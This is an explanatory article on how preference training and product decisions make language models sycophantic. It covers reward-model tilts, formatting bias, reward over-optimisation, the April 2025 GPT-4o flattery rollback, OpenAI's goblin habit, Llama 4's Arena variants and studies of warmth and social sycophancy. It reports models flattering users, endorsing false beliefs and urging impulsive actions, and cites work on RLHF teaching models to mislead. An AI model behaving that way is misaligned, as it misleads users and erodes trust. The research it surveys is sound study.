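The 30–40% figure is uncertain for several reasons. The instruction for endorsing answers forbade any hint that the user might be wrong, which probably made those answers sound more assured, and the researchers did not match the two groups for length or tone. Some of the tilt may reflect style. Some prompts also contain no mistake. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. In one of the templates, the user suggests the correct answer, where a positive tilt is not evidence of sycophancy. The count also treats a tiny tilt the same as a large one.

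The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model, which had no instruction to agree or correct. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one. Some match between the tilt and the selected answers was likely, because the same reward model measured the one and chose the other. But the tilt was measured on artificially polarised answers, and the result shows that it carries over to answers written without such instructions.

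They also compared one supervised model with a version further trained with PPO, and the PPO version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This fits the theory only loosely. If the reward favours correction on most prompts, sycophancy could rise overall only if the effects were larger on the remaining prompts, the training reward differed from the three they measured, or sycophancy learned on some prompts spread to others. Comparing a single pair of models isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

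### A few hundred biased comparisons

Shapira and colleagues take the raters' preferences as known. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2025), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (a different team from the one that measured typicality bias) instead used formatting to examine how much biased data it takes to tilt a real reward model. They started with at most 71,600 comparisons from a public dataset and deleted every example that used bold text or lists. They then added a small number of artificial pairs in which the two answers were identical except for the formatting, and the label always favoured the formatted one.

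They trained reward models on these mixtures and tested them on 200 new pairs for each kind of formatting. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the formatted version scored higher, with ties counting as half. A reward model that ignored formatting would score 50%.

| Biased pairs as a share of the data | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
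| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row represents at most about 500 biased pairs. For lists, about 100 were enough to move the figure by 20 points. With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, so each of the first two steps for bold text could be due to chance, but the jump from 66% to 88% is too large to be.

The conditions made the bias easy to learn. The researchers had removed every ordinary example of the formatting, so only the artificial pairs contained it, and they all favored the formatted answer. A reward model trained on ordinary data would also see well-formatted answers lose. The experiment shows that a small, perfectly consistent part of a dataset can set the reward for a feature when the rest of the data has no examples of it. It doesn't show that a faint preference spread across all the ratings has an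 equally large effect.

These percentages also measure only how often the formatted version scores higher, not by how much. Any margin is enough for best-of-N selection to pick it, but with PPO or DPO the size of the reward difference matters too.

In the next stage, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on its own answers, labelled by the biased reward models. The model already used bold text and lists often, and DPO with the biased rewards made it use both more. Their settings suggest that the higher values of β in the worked example are not extreme. They used a penalty coefficient of 0.1 for DPO, which is β = 10 in the notation used here, and started PPO at 0.01, which is β = 100. But they trained for only one or two passes over the data, so both runs may have ended far from the best policy for their settings.

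Ordinary data contains larger skews than these. In about 50,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models, bold text appeared in 7.6% of the answers that users preferred and 4.5% of those they rejected. On another benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Length shows a similar pattern, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew towards longer answers. These figures don't prove that anyone likes bold text or length for its own sake, since a careful answer may also be longer and better organised.

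### Features that accompany quality

A reward model can tilt towards a feature that raters don't care about. Suppose the better of two answers is also the longer one in 70% of pairs, and raters pick the better answer 80% of the time, regardless of length. The longer answer is then better and chosen in 56% of pairs, and worse but still chosen in 6%, so it wins 62% of comparisons. A reward model that could detect length but not quality would learn to score the longer answer 0.49 higher, more than the 0.405 difference that a 60% preference for agreement produces.

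Real reward models can detect some aspects of quality, such as fluency, but not others. Where the text doesn't reveal quality, the best available clue is a feature that usually accompanies quality, so training on comparisons will give that feature a positive weight.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse this problem for a simplified form of DPO, in which the policy's preference for an answer is a weighted sum of features and the differences between answers are small. They identify two ways a spurious feature can gain weight. One is "mean spurious bias", in which preferred answers have more of the feature on average. The other is "correlation leakage", in which the feature varies with quality and picks up some of the weight that should go to quality.

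With a single quality feature and a single spurious one, both on the same scale, their solution gives the spurious feature a weight proportional to

$$\mu_x - \rho\,\mu_q$$

where $\mu_x$ is the preferred answer's average lead in the spurious feature, $\mu_q$ is its average lead in quality, and $\rho$ measures how closely the two leads go together. Moya and colleagues prove that the weight is generally not zero if preferred answers have more of the feature or the feature correlates with quality. Their formula also contains an important exception. If raters choose by quality alone, following the Bradley-Terry formula, preferred answers lead in the spurious feature only because they lead in quality. In this approximation $\mu_x$ is then equal to $\rho\mu_q$, and the weight is zero.

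A spurious feature's correlation with quality is therefore harmless when the reward model can measure quality directly and raters ignore the feature itself. It does harm if either condition fails. In the length example, the reward model could not detect quality, so it had no measure of quality to subtract. Raters may like agreement itself, in which case $\mu_x$ is larger than quality alone explains.

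More comparisons of the same kind do not help, because both terms depend on the distribution that the comparisons come from. Moya, Matlia and colleagues repeat this point in a follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026). A wrong weight on length may do no visible damage while longer answers are still better, but it causes errors when that correlation changes. Training can itself change the correlation, because a policy can add words far more easily than it can add accuracy.

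The effect can be very large when the correlation is strong. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied an artificial setting where a keyword accompanied better answers. PPO and DPO raised the keyword's frequency from 19% of answers to nearly 100%, even though GPT-4.1, which supplied the labels, chose the version without the keyword 79% of the time when the content was otherwise similar. Selection no longer amplified the keyword when answers with and without it were of similar quality.

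Even if answers with a feature won most comparisons, raters may not have liked the feature itself. Pairs of answers that differ only in that feature can show whether raters liked it.

### When more pressure makes answers worse

Researchers had studied the general problem well before these papers. In 2022, Gao and colleagues described reward over-optimisation, in which training against an imperfect learned reward eventually lowers the true quality of the answers while the learned reward keeps rising. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, they derived scaling laws for the effect, and Rafailov and colleagues later found related forms of it in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Amplification also occurs outside language models. Zhao and colleagues had shown that image classifiers could make associations between gender and activities stronger than they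 were in the training data.

A simple example shows why quality can rise first and fall later. Suppose the content and length scores of the base policy's answers to a prompt are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is the content score plus half the length score. Training with pressure β raises the average content score by β and the average length score by β/2.

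Now suppose that an unusual length reduces an answer's real value by the square of the length score, and that the reward model has missed this cost. The average real value changes by

$$\beta - \frac{\beta^2}{4}$$

The quality of the answers rises until β = 2, returns to its starting point at β = 4, and falls below it after that. Over the same range, the reward model's average score rises steadily, by 1.25 for each unit of β. Quality improves at low β because the gain in content outweighs the excess length, but beyond β = 2 the harm from the excess length grows faster than the gain.

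Developers can detect this kind of decline by asking people to compare answers from different stages of training, if those people notice the excess length. But raters who prefer agreement 60% of the time would keep preferring the more sycophantic versions as accuracy fell.

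## How separate training and product decisions add up

The calculations so far assume one set of ratings and one round of training. But a commercial chatbot results from many decisions, often made by different teams, about which rewards to use, which version to release and what data to give the next model. If several of these decisions push the model slightly towards agreeing with users, the combined change can be large even though each decision looked harmless.

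### Three ways that small shifts accumulate

Shifts can add up within one round of training. A developer that uses several reward signals gives each one a weight, $w$, and trains on the sum:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_k r_k$$

The total reward tilt is then the same weighted sum of the separate tilts.

Suppose the base policy agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and β is 5. The main reward signal favours corrections, with a tilt of −0.30. Three teams each propose a change that adds 0.15 to the tilt. If all answers within each group get the same reward, as before, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{5 \times \text{tilt}}$.

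| Changes included | Total tilt | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | 5% |
| Any one | −0.15 | 11% |
| Any two | 0 | 20% |
| All three | +0.15 | 35% |

Each change raises agreement by about five percentage points when a team tests it alone. Adding three such rises to the original 5% gives a forecast of about 21%, far below the actual 35%. The forecast is too low because a given change in tilt has a larger effect on agreement as agreement rises toward 50%.

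Working with odds avoids this error. Each change multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.1, so multiplying the three effects gives the right answer. But the teams would first have to detect each effect separately. With 100 test prompts per version, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points, so they could mistake a five-point rise for noise.

A change can also raise agreement without rewarding it. If the weights must add up to one, a new signal that neither rewards nor penalises agreement but takes half the total weight cuts the main signal's contribution from −0.30 to −0.15. Agreement then rises to 11%, just as it would with a signal that rewarded agreement slightly.

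Shifts can also accumulate when developers choose which version to release. Developers often train several candidates and compare them in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Suppose users prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time and otherwise choose at random. In side-by-side comparisons, the version with all three changes would beat the original about 53% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about one point, so the company would see a clear win but could not tell from the win rate alone that agreement had caused it.

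Shifts can also carry over between models, because developers train new models on answers from existing ones. Suppose fine-tuning exactly reproduces the share of agreeing answers in its data, and each new model then trains with a tilt of 0.15 at β = 5. If all the fine-tuning data come from the previous model, agreement rises from 35% in the first model to 53% in the second and 70% in the third. Three rounds at β = 5 have the same effect as one round at β = 15.

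Mixing in other data slows this down. If half the data come from a source in which only 20% of answers agree with mistakes, that share reaches 44% in the second model and 50% in the third, then levels off at about 57% in later models.

The effects of real changes may not simply add up. Two signals that respond to the same feature of an answer may overlap, and a change to the training data can alter the base policy as well as the reward. The example shows why a developer needs to test the combined model for the behaviour, even after testing each part.

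### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI both combined reward signals and chose between versions in producing its withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, its practice was to test many small training adjustments independently, combine them into one model and then evaluate that model for launch. The company had released five major updates this way since May 2024.

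The April update to ChatGPT combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

In an "early assessment", OpenAI said that each change may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

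OpenAI added the thumbs signal to the training, but how much it contributed to the model's sycophancy is a judgement. To measure that contribution, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with one change removed at a time, and its post reports no such experiment. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

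OpenAI reviewed the combined model before launch. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a launch specifically tracked sycophancy.

Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back a model with good results. It launched the model because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

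OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so user approval served both as a reward during training and as evidence for releasing the trained model. An A/B test like this is a poor way to detect that a model has learned to seek approval, because such a model should do well on it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

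Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers produced many versions of the update to choose from and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

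The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told the newspaper that this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag the problem. Both could be true if the discussion happened outside the formal tests, but the published accounts do not make clear whether it did.

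The rollback restored a model that was already sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the reporters count GG among them. If a company compares each update only with the version before it, several small increases in sycophancy can each pass review. Also comparing each update with a fixed older version would reveal the total increase.

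### Goblins and reused data

A much less serious problem at OpenAI shows how reused data can carry a habit into later models. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful style.

ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI used a system prompt to instruct the model to be a playful, wise mentor who avoided taking serious subjects too seriously, and a separate reward signal to encourage this style in training. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI found the increase while investigating users' complaints that the model was overfamiliar, after a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked to include the two words in the check. The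 increase did not seem alarming at the time.

Creature metaphors became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", making the word about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The system prompt's instruction to use playful language could explain part of that concentration. OpenAI therefore compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher. This is a reward tilt, although the post does not give its size.

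The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature words became more common in samples with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The formulas for a single prompt don't account for this spread from one kind of prompt to another.

The habit could then also spread through data reuse, because OpenAI used some of the answers generated during reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

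OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward that favoured goblins, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query.

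Direct evidence shows that the habit got into GPT-5.5's training data. It is less clear how much of the increase came from those data, because OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.5 with the original reward before removing it. Training the same model on filtered and unfiltered data would separate the two causes, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

Mentions of goblins are easy to trace because a program can count them. The word is rare and ordinary questions seldom call for it, so an increase stands out. Two answers to the same task can differ in whether they mention a goblin without differing much in quality, which makes it easier to see what raises the reward. Agreement with users is much harder to study this way. An answer that says "you're right" may simply be correct, so someone has to check the user's claim before counting the answer as sycophantic.

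A harmless habit is also likely to survive review, because few people would delay a release over one odd metaphor. The habit can then pass into the next model's data. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted goblins, so the case is an unusually clear example of a tendency that developed without anyone intending it.

### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI's descriptions of both cases depend on records that outsiders do not have. The company has not published the weights of its reward signals, the results of the A/B tests or the training data. It gives its goblin figures as percentages without counts, so a reader cannot tell how many responses contained the word before its use increased by 175%. Nobody outside the company can retrain either model to test the explanations.

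Users could see the flattery and the goblins for themselves, so the behaviour is not in doubt. Both posts also admit mistakes, which OpenAI is less likely to have invented. OpenAI may still have been selective about which causes it emphasised. For example, it lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure, but does not say whether HH's effect on daily visits influenced the launch. The newspaper's sources say that HH did well on daily visits, but some of them are anonymous, and they cannot establish from memory how much each training change contributed.

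Data reuse is similarly hard to follow at other companies. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta says that it uses models to generate new training data but does not say how much. Without knowing the amount and the source, outsiders cannot estimate how much of an older model's behaviour a newer one has inherited.

### Leaderboards as a filter on releases

Public leaderboards provide a better record of selection. Users of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, vote between answers from two anonymous models. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model. A high rank brings publicity, so companies have a reason to release whichever version the voters like best.

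Meta's Llama 4 became the best-known example. Software developer Simon Willison quotes the April 2025 launch announcement, in which Meta reported an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That score put it second on the leaderboard, but The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the standard release later ranked 32nd.

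LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit", as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* recounts. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

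The fall from second to 32nd place exaggerates the difference between the two versions because, according to The Decoder, many models had nearly equal scores. Still, they had almost the same name and got very different results from the same kind of voter.

Companies can also test many versions of a model privately before choosing one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Arena's policy let companies test variants under anonymous labels and withdraw them without publishing their scores. Choosing the variant that scores best amounts to best-of-N selection applied to whole models.

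Testing many variants can raise a published score through luck alone, because every score is based on a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the gap was not surprising. If 27 equally good variants had margins that wide, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average.

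How much luck matters in practice is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says in one passage that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, but in another it gives about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena replied that the size of the effect depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. A model with an 11-point lead is expected to win about 51.6% of comparisons, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead. The simulation seems a poor guide to the real gain, and Arena's figure is more plausible for scores based on thousands of votes.

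New votes correct a score that was high by chance, but not a preference that voters share. If a company releases the variant with the most cheerful answers because voters like cheerfulness, new voters will tend to like it too. Arena argued that any substantial boost has to come from a better model, which is true only if "better" means more popular with voters. Willison objected that the organisers' initial response did not address the main problem, which is that choosing the best of dozens of private tests encourages companies to game the leaderboard.

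Singh and colleagues also tested two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap slightly, so it's unclear how much of the gap was real. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. As of September 2025, it still let companies test several variants privately, but it marked a newly released model's score as preliminary until the model had received enough fresh votes (LMArena, 2025). Under its policy, LMArena also shares conversation data with the companies whose unreleased models it tests, which can help them tune their next models for the same voters.

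Singh and colleagues estimated how much training on Arena data could help by fine-tuning a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that the result does not show an equal gain among human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge. The researchers point out that ArenaHard scores correlate closely with Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

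### Adjusting rankings for style

A leaderboard can try to separate voters' views of an answer's content from their views of its presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang did this in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, using the same kind of two-part formula that separates quality from other features in raters' choices. In their formula, a model's strength replaces an answer's quality, and style is the other feature.

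For length, the researchers started with the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The full version also has terms for headings, bold text and lists.

Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The Decoder reports that the experimental version of Llama 4 dropped from second to fifth. The standard release ranked 32nd, so length and formatting, at least as this method measured them, explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions.

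Arena later adjusted its ranking for emoji and tone as well, using a Gemini model to classify each answer's tone. Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 dropped in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy the result. Users who choose an emotional answer are therefore not always choosing flattery.

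These adjustments can remove part of the advantage that an answer gains from its quality. If a careful explanation is both longer and better, the formula may attribute some of the effect of its quality to its length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call for randomised trials. The adjustments can also leave in an advantage that an answer gains by agreeing with a user's mistake, because none of the style terms measures such agreement.

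In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes. Later that month, it introduced automatic evaluations that use reward models based on millions of user preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. Developers that use these evaluations to select models could pass on the voters' leanings without collecting new votes.

### Training models to sound warm

A company may decide to make its chatbot sound friendlier without meaning to change what it tells people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether the tone can be changed without changing the content. The paper is the later version of a 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

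Researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer style while keeping their factual content. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 8B (8 billion parameters) to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten answers. This training used no judgements of which answer was better, so the experiment tests the effect of a style decision separately from that of preference training.

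The researchers tested the original and warm models on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 points on medicine. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages and presumably describes the worst-affected conditions.)

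The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals depended on what the user said. Warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher when the user expressed sadness, but only 5.2 points higher when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When the user stated a mistaken belief, the gap was 11 points, which suggests that warm models were more willing to endorse the mistake.

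Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold and direct. The cold models' error rates ranged from three points above the originals' to 13 points below, so general damage from fine-tuning cannot explain the warm models' results. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but this explains little of the increase in errors, which was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

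A company that relied on standard tests would have missed most of the problem. The warm models performed about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge, mathematical reasoning and refusal of harmful requests, except that the warm Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

The experiment in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* does not fully isolate the effect of a warm tone, because the rewriting instructions asked for validation of the user's feelings as well as more empathy and an informal style. A model trained to validate feelings may also start to validate beliefs. The instructions also required accuracy, but the researchers compared only 50 rewritten answers with the originals, so they could have missed some factual changes.

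Putting the same warmth instructions in a system prompt reduced accuracy less, and less consistently, than fine-tuning did. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every method of making a model warmer would reduce its accuracy, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement. Commercial developers can also reward accuracy alongside warmth, which this experiment did not do. Whether that would prevent the loss of accuracy depends partly on how often raters choose a pleasing answer over an accurate one.

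## Whether pleasing answers win over accurate ones

Discussions of preference training often conflate three claims. The first is that a pleasing feature, such as agreement with the user, raises an answer's rating when the competing answers are equally accurate. The second is that raters sometimes choose a pleasing false answer over a true one. The third, and most serious, is that training on such choices makes the model less accurate overall.

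Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. Raters who choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers may still pick the true answer whenever they can identify it. Raters who sometimes reward falsehoods can still make a model more accurate overall. Suppose one prompt in ten contains a mistaken belief, and training cuts accuracy on those prompts from 60% to 40% because raters like to see their beliefs confirmed. If training also raises accuracy on all other prompts from 70% to 80%, overall accuracy rises from 69% to 76%, even though the model has become more sycophantic.

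### Agreement between equally accurate answers

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tried to distinguish how much raters favour agreement from how much they favour accuracy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and how well the answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature contributed to the crowdworkers' choices. This model has the same form as the two-part formula for raters' judgements, with a weight for each feature.

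The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs excluded from its training, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. All else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

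If agreement raises an answer's chance of winning by the full six points, agreeing answers win 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, which gives a reward difference of 0.24. In the simple case where all agreeing answers to a prompt earn the same reward, a policy that initially agrees 20% of the time would agree 45% of the time at β = 5.

However, GPT-4 judged whether answers were equally accurate in this analysis, and it may have missed errors. The feature for agreement is also broad. A vegetarian recipe matches the preferences of a user who asked for one, and raters should reward it. Part of the estimated weight may therefore reflect raters rewarding answers that gave users what they asked for.

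Not every pleasing feature has a measurable effect on ratings. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested a friendly tone separately from agreement. Participants read replies to a personal dilemma, written either in a neutral style or with the same content in the voice of a close friend. The friendlier style did not significantly change the rated quality. In their 2025 preprint of the same title, the estimated gain from the friendlier style for replies that criticised the user was 0.26 on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.59. A modest effect is still possible, but in the same experiment the content of the reply clearly mattered more than its tone.

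### When the pleasing answer is false

Sharma and colleagues also compared answers that confirmed a user's mistaken belief with answers that corrected it. Both people and reward models tended to prefer the correct answer, but they chose convincingly written sycophantic answers "a non-negligible fraction of the time". This supports the claim that raters sometimes reward a pleasing falsehood, but not that they usually do.

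The false answers were also unusually persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that, for the human part of the study, the researchers had explicitly instructed a model to deceive its readers. The results therefore show how people respond to skilful false answers, but are less informative about how often raters see such answers in ordinary training data.

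A rater may choose a false answer because they missed the mistake, or because they noticed it but liked that the answer agreed with them. Crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues often missed mistakes when an answer sounded assertive. A preference for a false answer is therefore poor evidence that people care more about agreement than truth.

To see how such preferences affect selection, Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection. As they optimised more strongly, some forms of sycophancy became more common and others became rarer. They then made a second version of the reward model by adding a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. Best-of-N selection with this version produced more truthful answers.

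The same base policy generated the candidates in both cases, so more truthful answers were available, and the ordinary reward model had ranked some of them below less truthful ones. This fits Shapira and colleagues' later finding that public reward models favoured the user's side on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

Assistants released in 2023 were often easy to sway. Sharma and colleagues tested five of them, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, using their SycophancyEval prompts. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%, while GPT-4 was the least affected. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on poems and arguments that the user claimed to like. If a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, even though they could name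 the right poet when asked.

All five assistants had been trained with human feedback, so without versions from earlier stages to compare them with, these tests can't show that the training caused the behaviour.

### Affirmation in personal advice

When a user asks whether they treated a friend badly, there may be no reference to check the answer against. Cheng and colleagues use "social sycophancy" to mean excessive affirmation of a person's actions, perspectives or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

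The researchers collected 3,027 requests for advice that already had a human answer, either a popular Reddit comment or a professional columnist's reply. They gave the same requests to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. GPT-4o then judged whether each response explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, explicitly disapproved, or did neither. The main measure, the endorsement rate, excludes responses that did neither.

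The *Science* abstract reports that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", which is a difference in percentage points. The counts in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues give an endorsement rate of 39% for people and an average of 87% for the models, a gap of 48 points. The models' rate was therefore more than twice the human rate. A relative increase of 49% would have put it at 58%.

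The same counts show how much the measure depends on leaving out responses without an explicit stance.

| Response to a request for advice | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly affirmed the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly disapproved | 19% | 3% |
| Did neither | 68% | 72% |
| Affirmed, as a share of explicit responses | 39% | 87% |

Models affirmed users about twice as often as people did, but the larger difference was in disapproval. People criticised the user in about one in five responses, and models in about one in thirty. Mistral 7B and Qwen explicitly affirmed users about as often as people did, or less often, so their high endorsement rates came from how seldom they disapproved.

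The human responses used for comparison are also biased. Anonymous Reddit users can be blunter than a friend, and the most popular comment may be popular because it is harsh. The gap shows that models respond differently from these advisers, but it doesn't show which response was right.

Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and the community votes. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the community had blamed the poster, so the human rate of siding with the poster was 0% by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. A model that answered at random would do so in half of them, so researchers can't tell from this test alone whether the models favour the user or judge poorly. To find out, they would also need to know how often the models blame people whom the community cleared.

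The models varied most on statements about harmful behaviour, such as lying or forging a signature. When they took an explicit position, they endorsed the action 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. GPT-5 endorsed it 57% of the time, but took an explicit position in only 8% of its responses. This test had no human answers for comparison.

### What people prefer in an adviser

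Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects of affirmation. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from the Reddit forum. The community had blamed the author of each post, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either affirmed or criticised the author's actions. One experiment also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

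In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. A hidden instruction told the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

The table gives the estimated effect of an affirming reply compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Participant's rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict |
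|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
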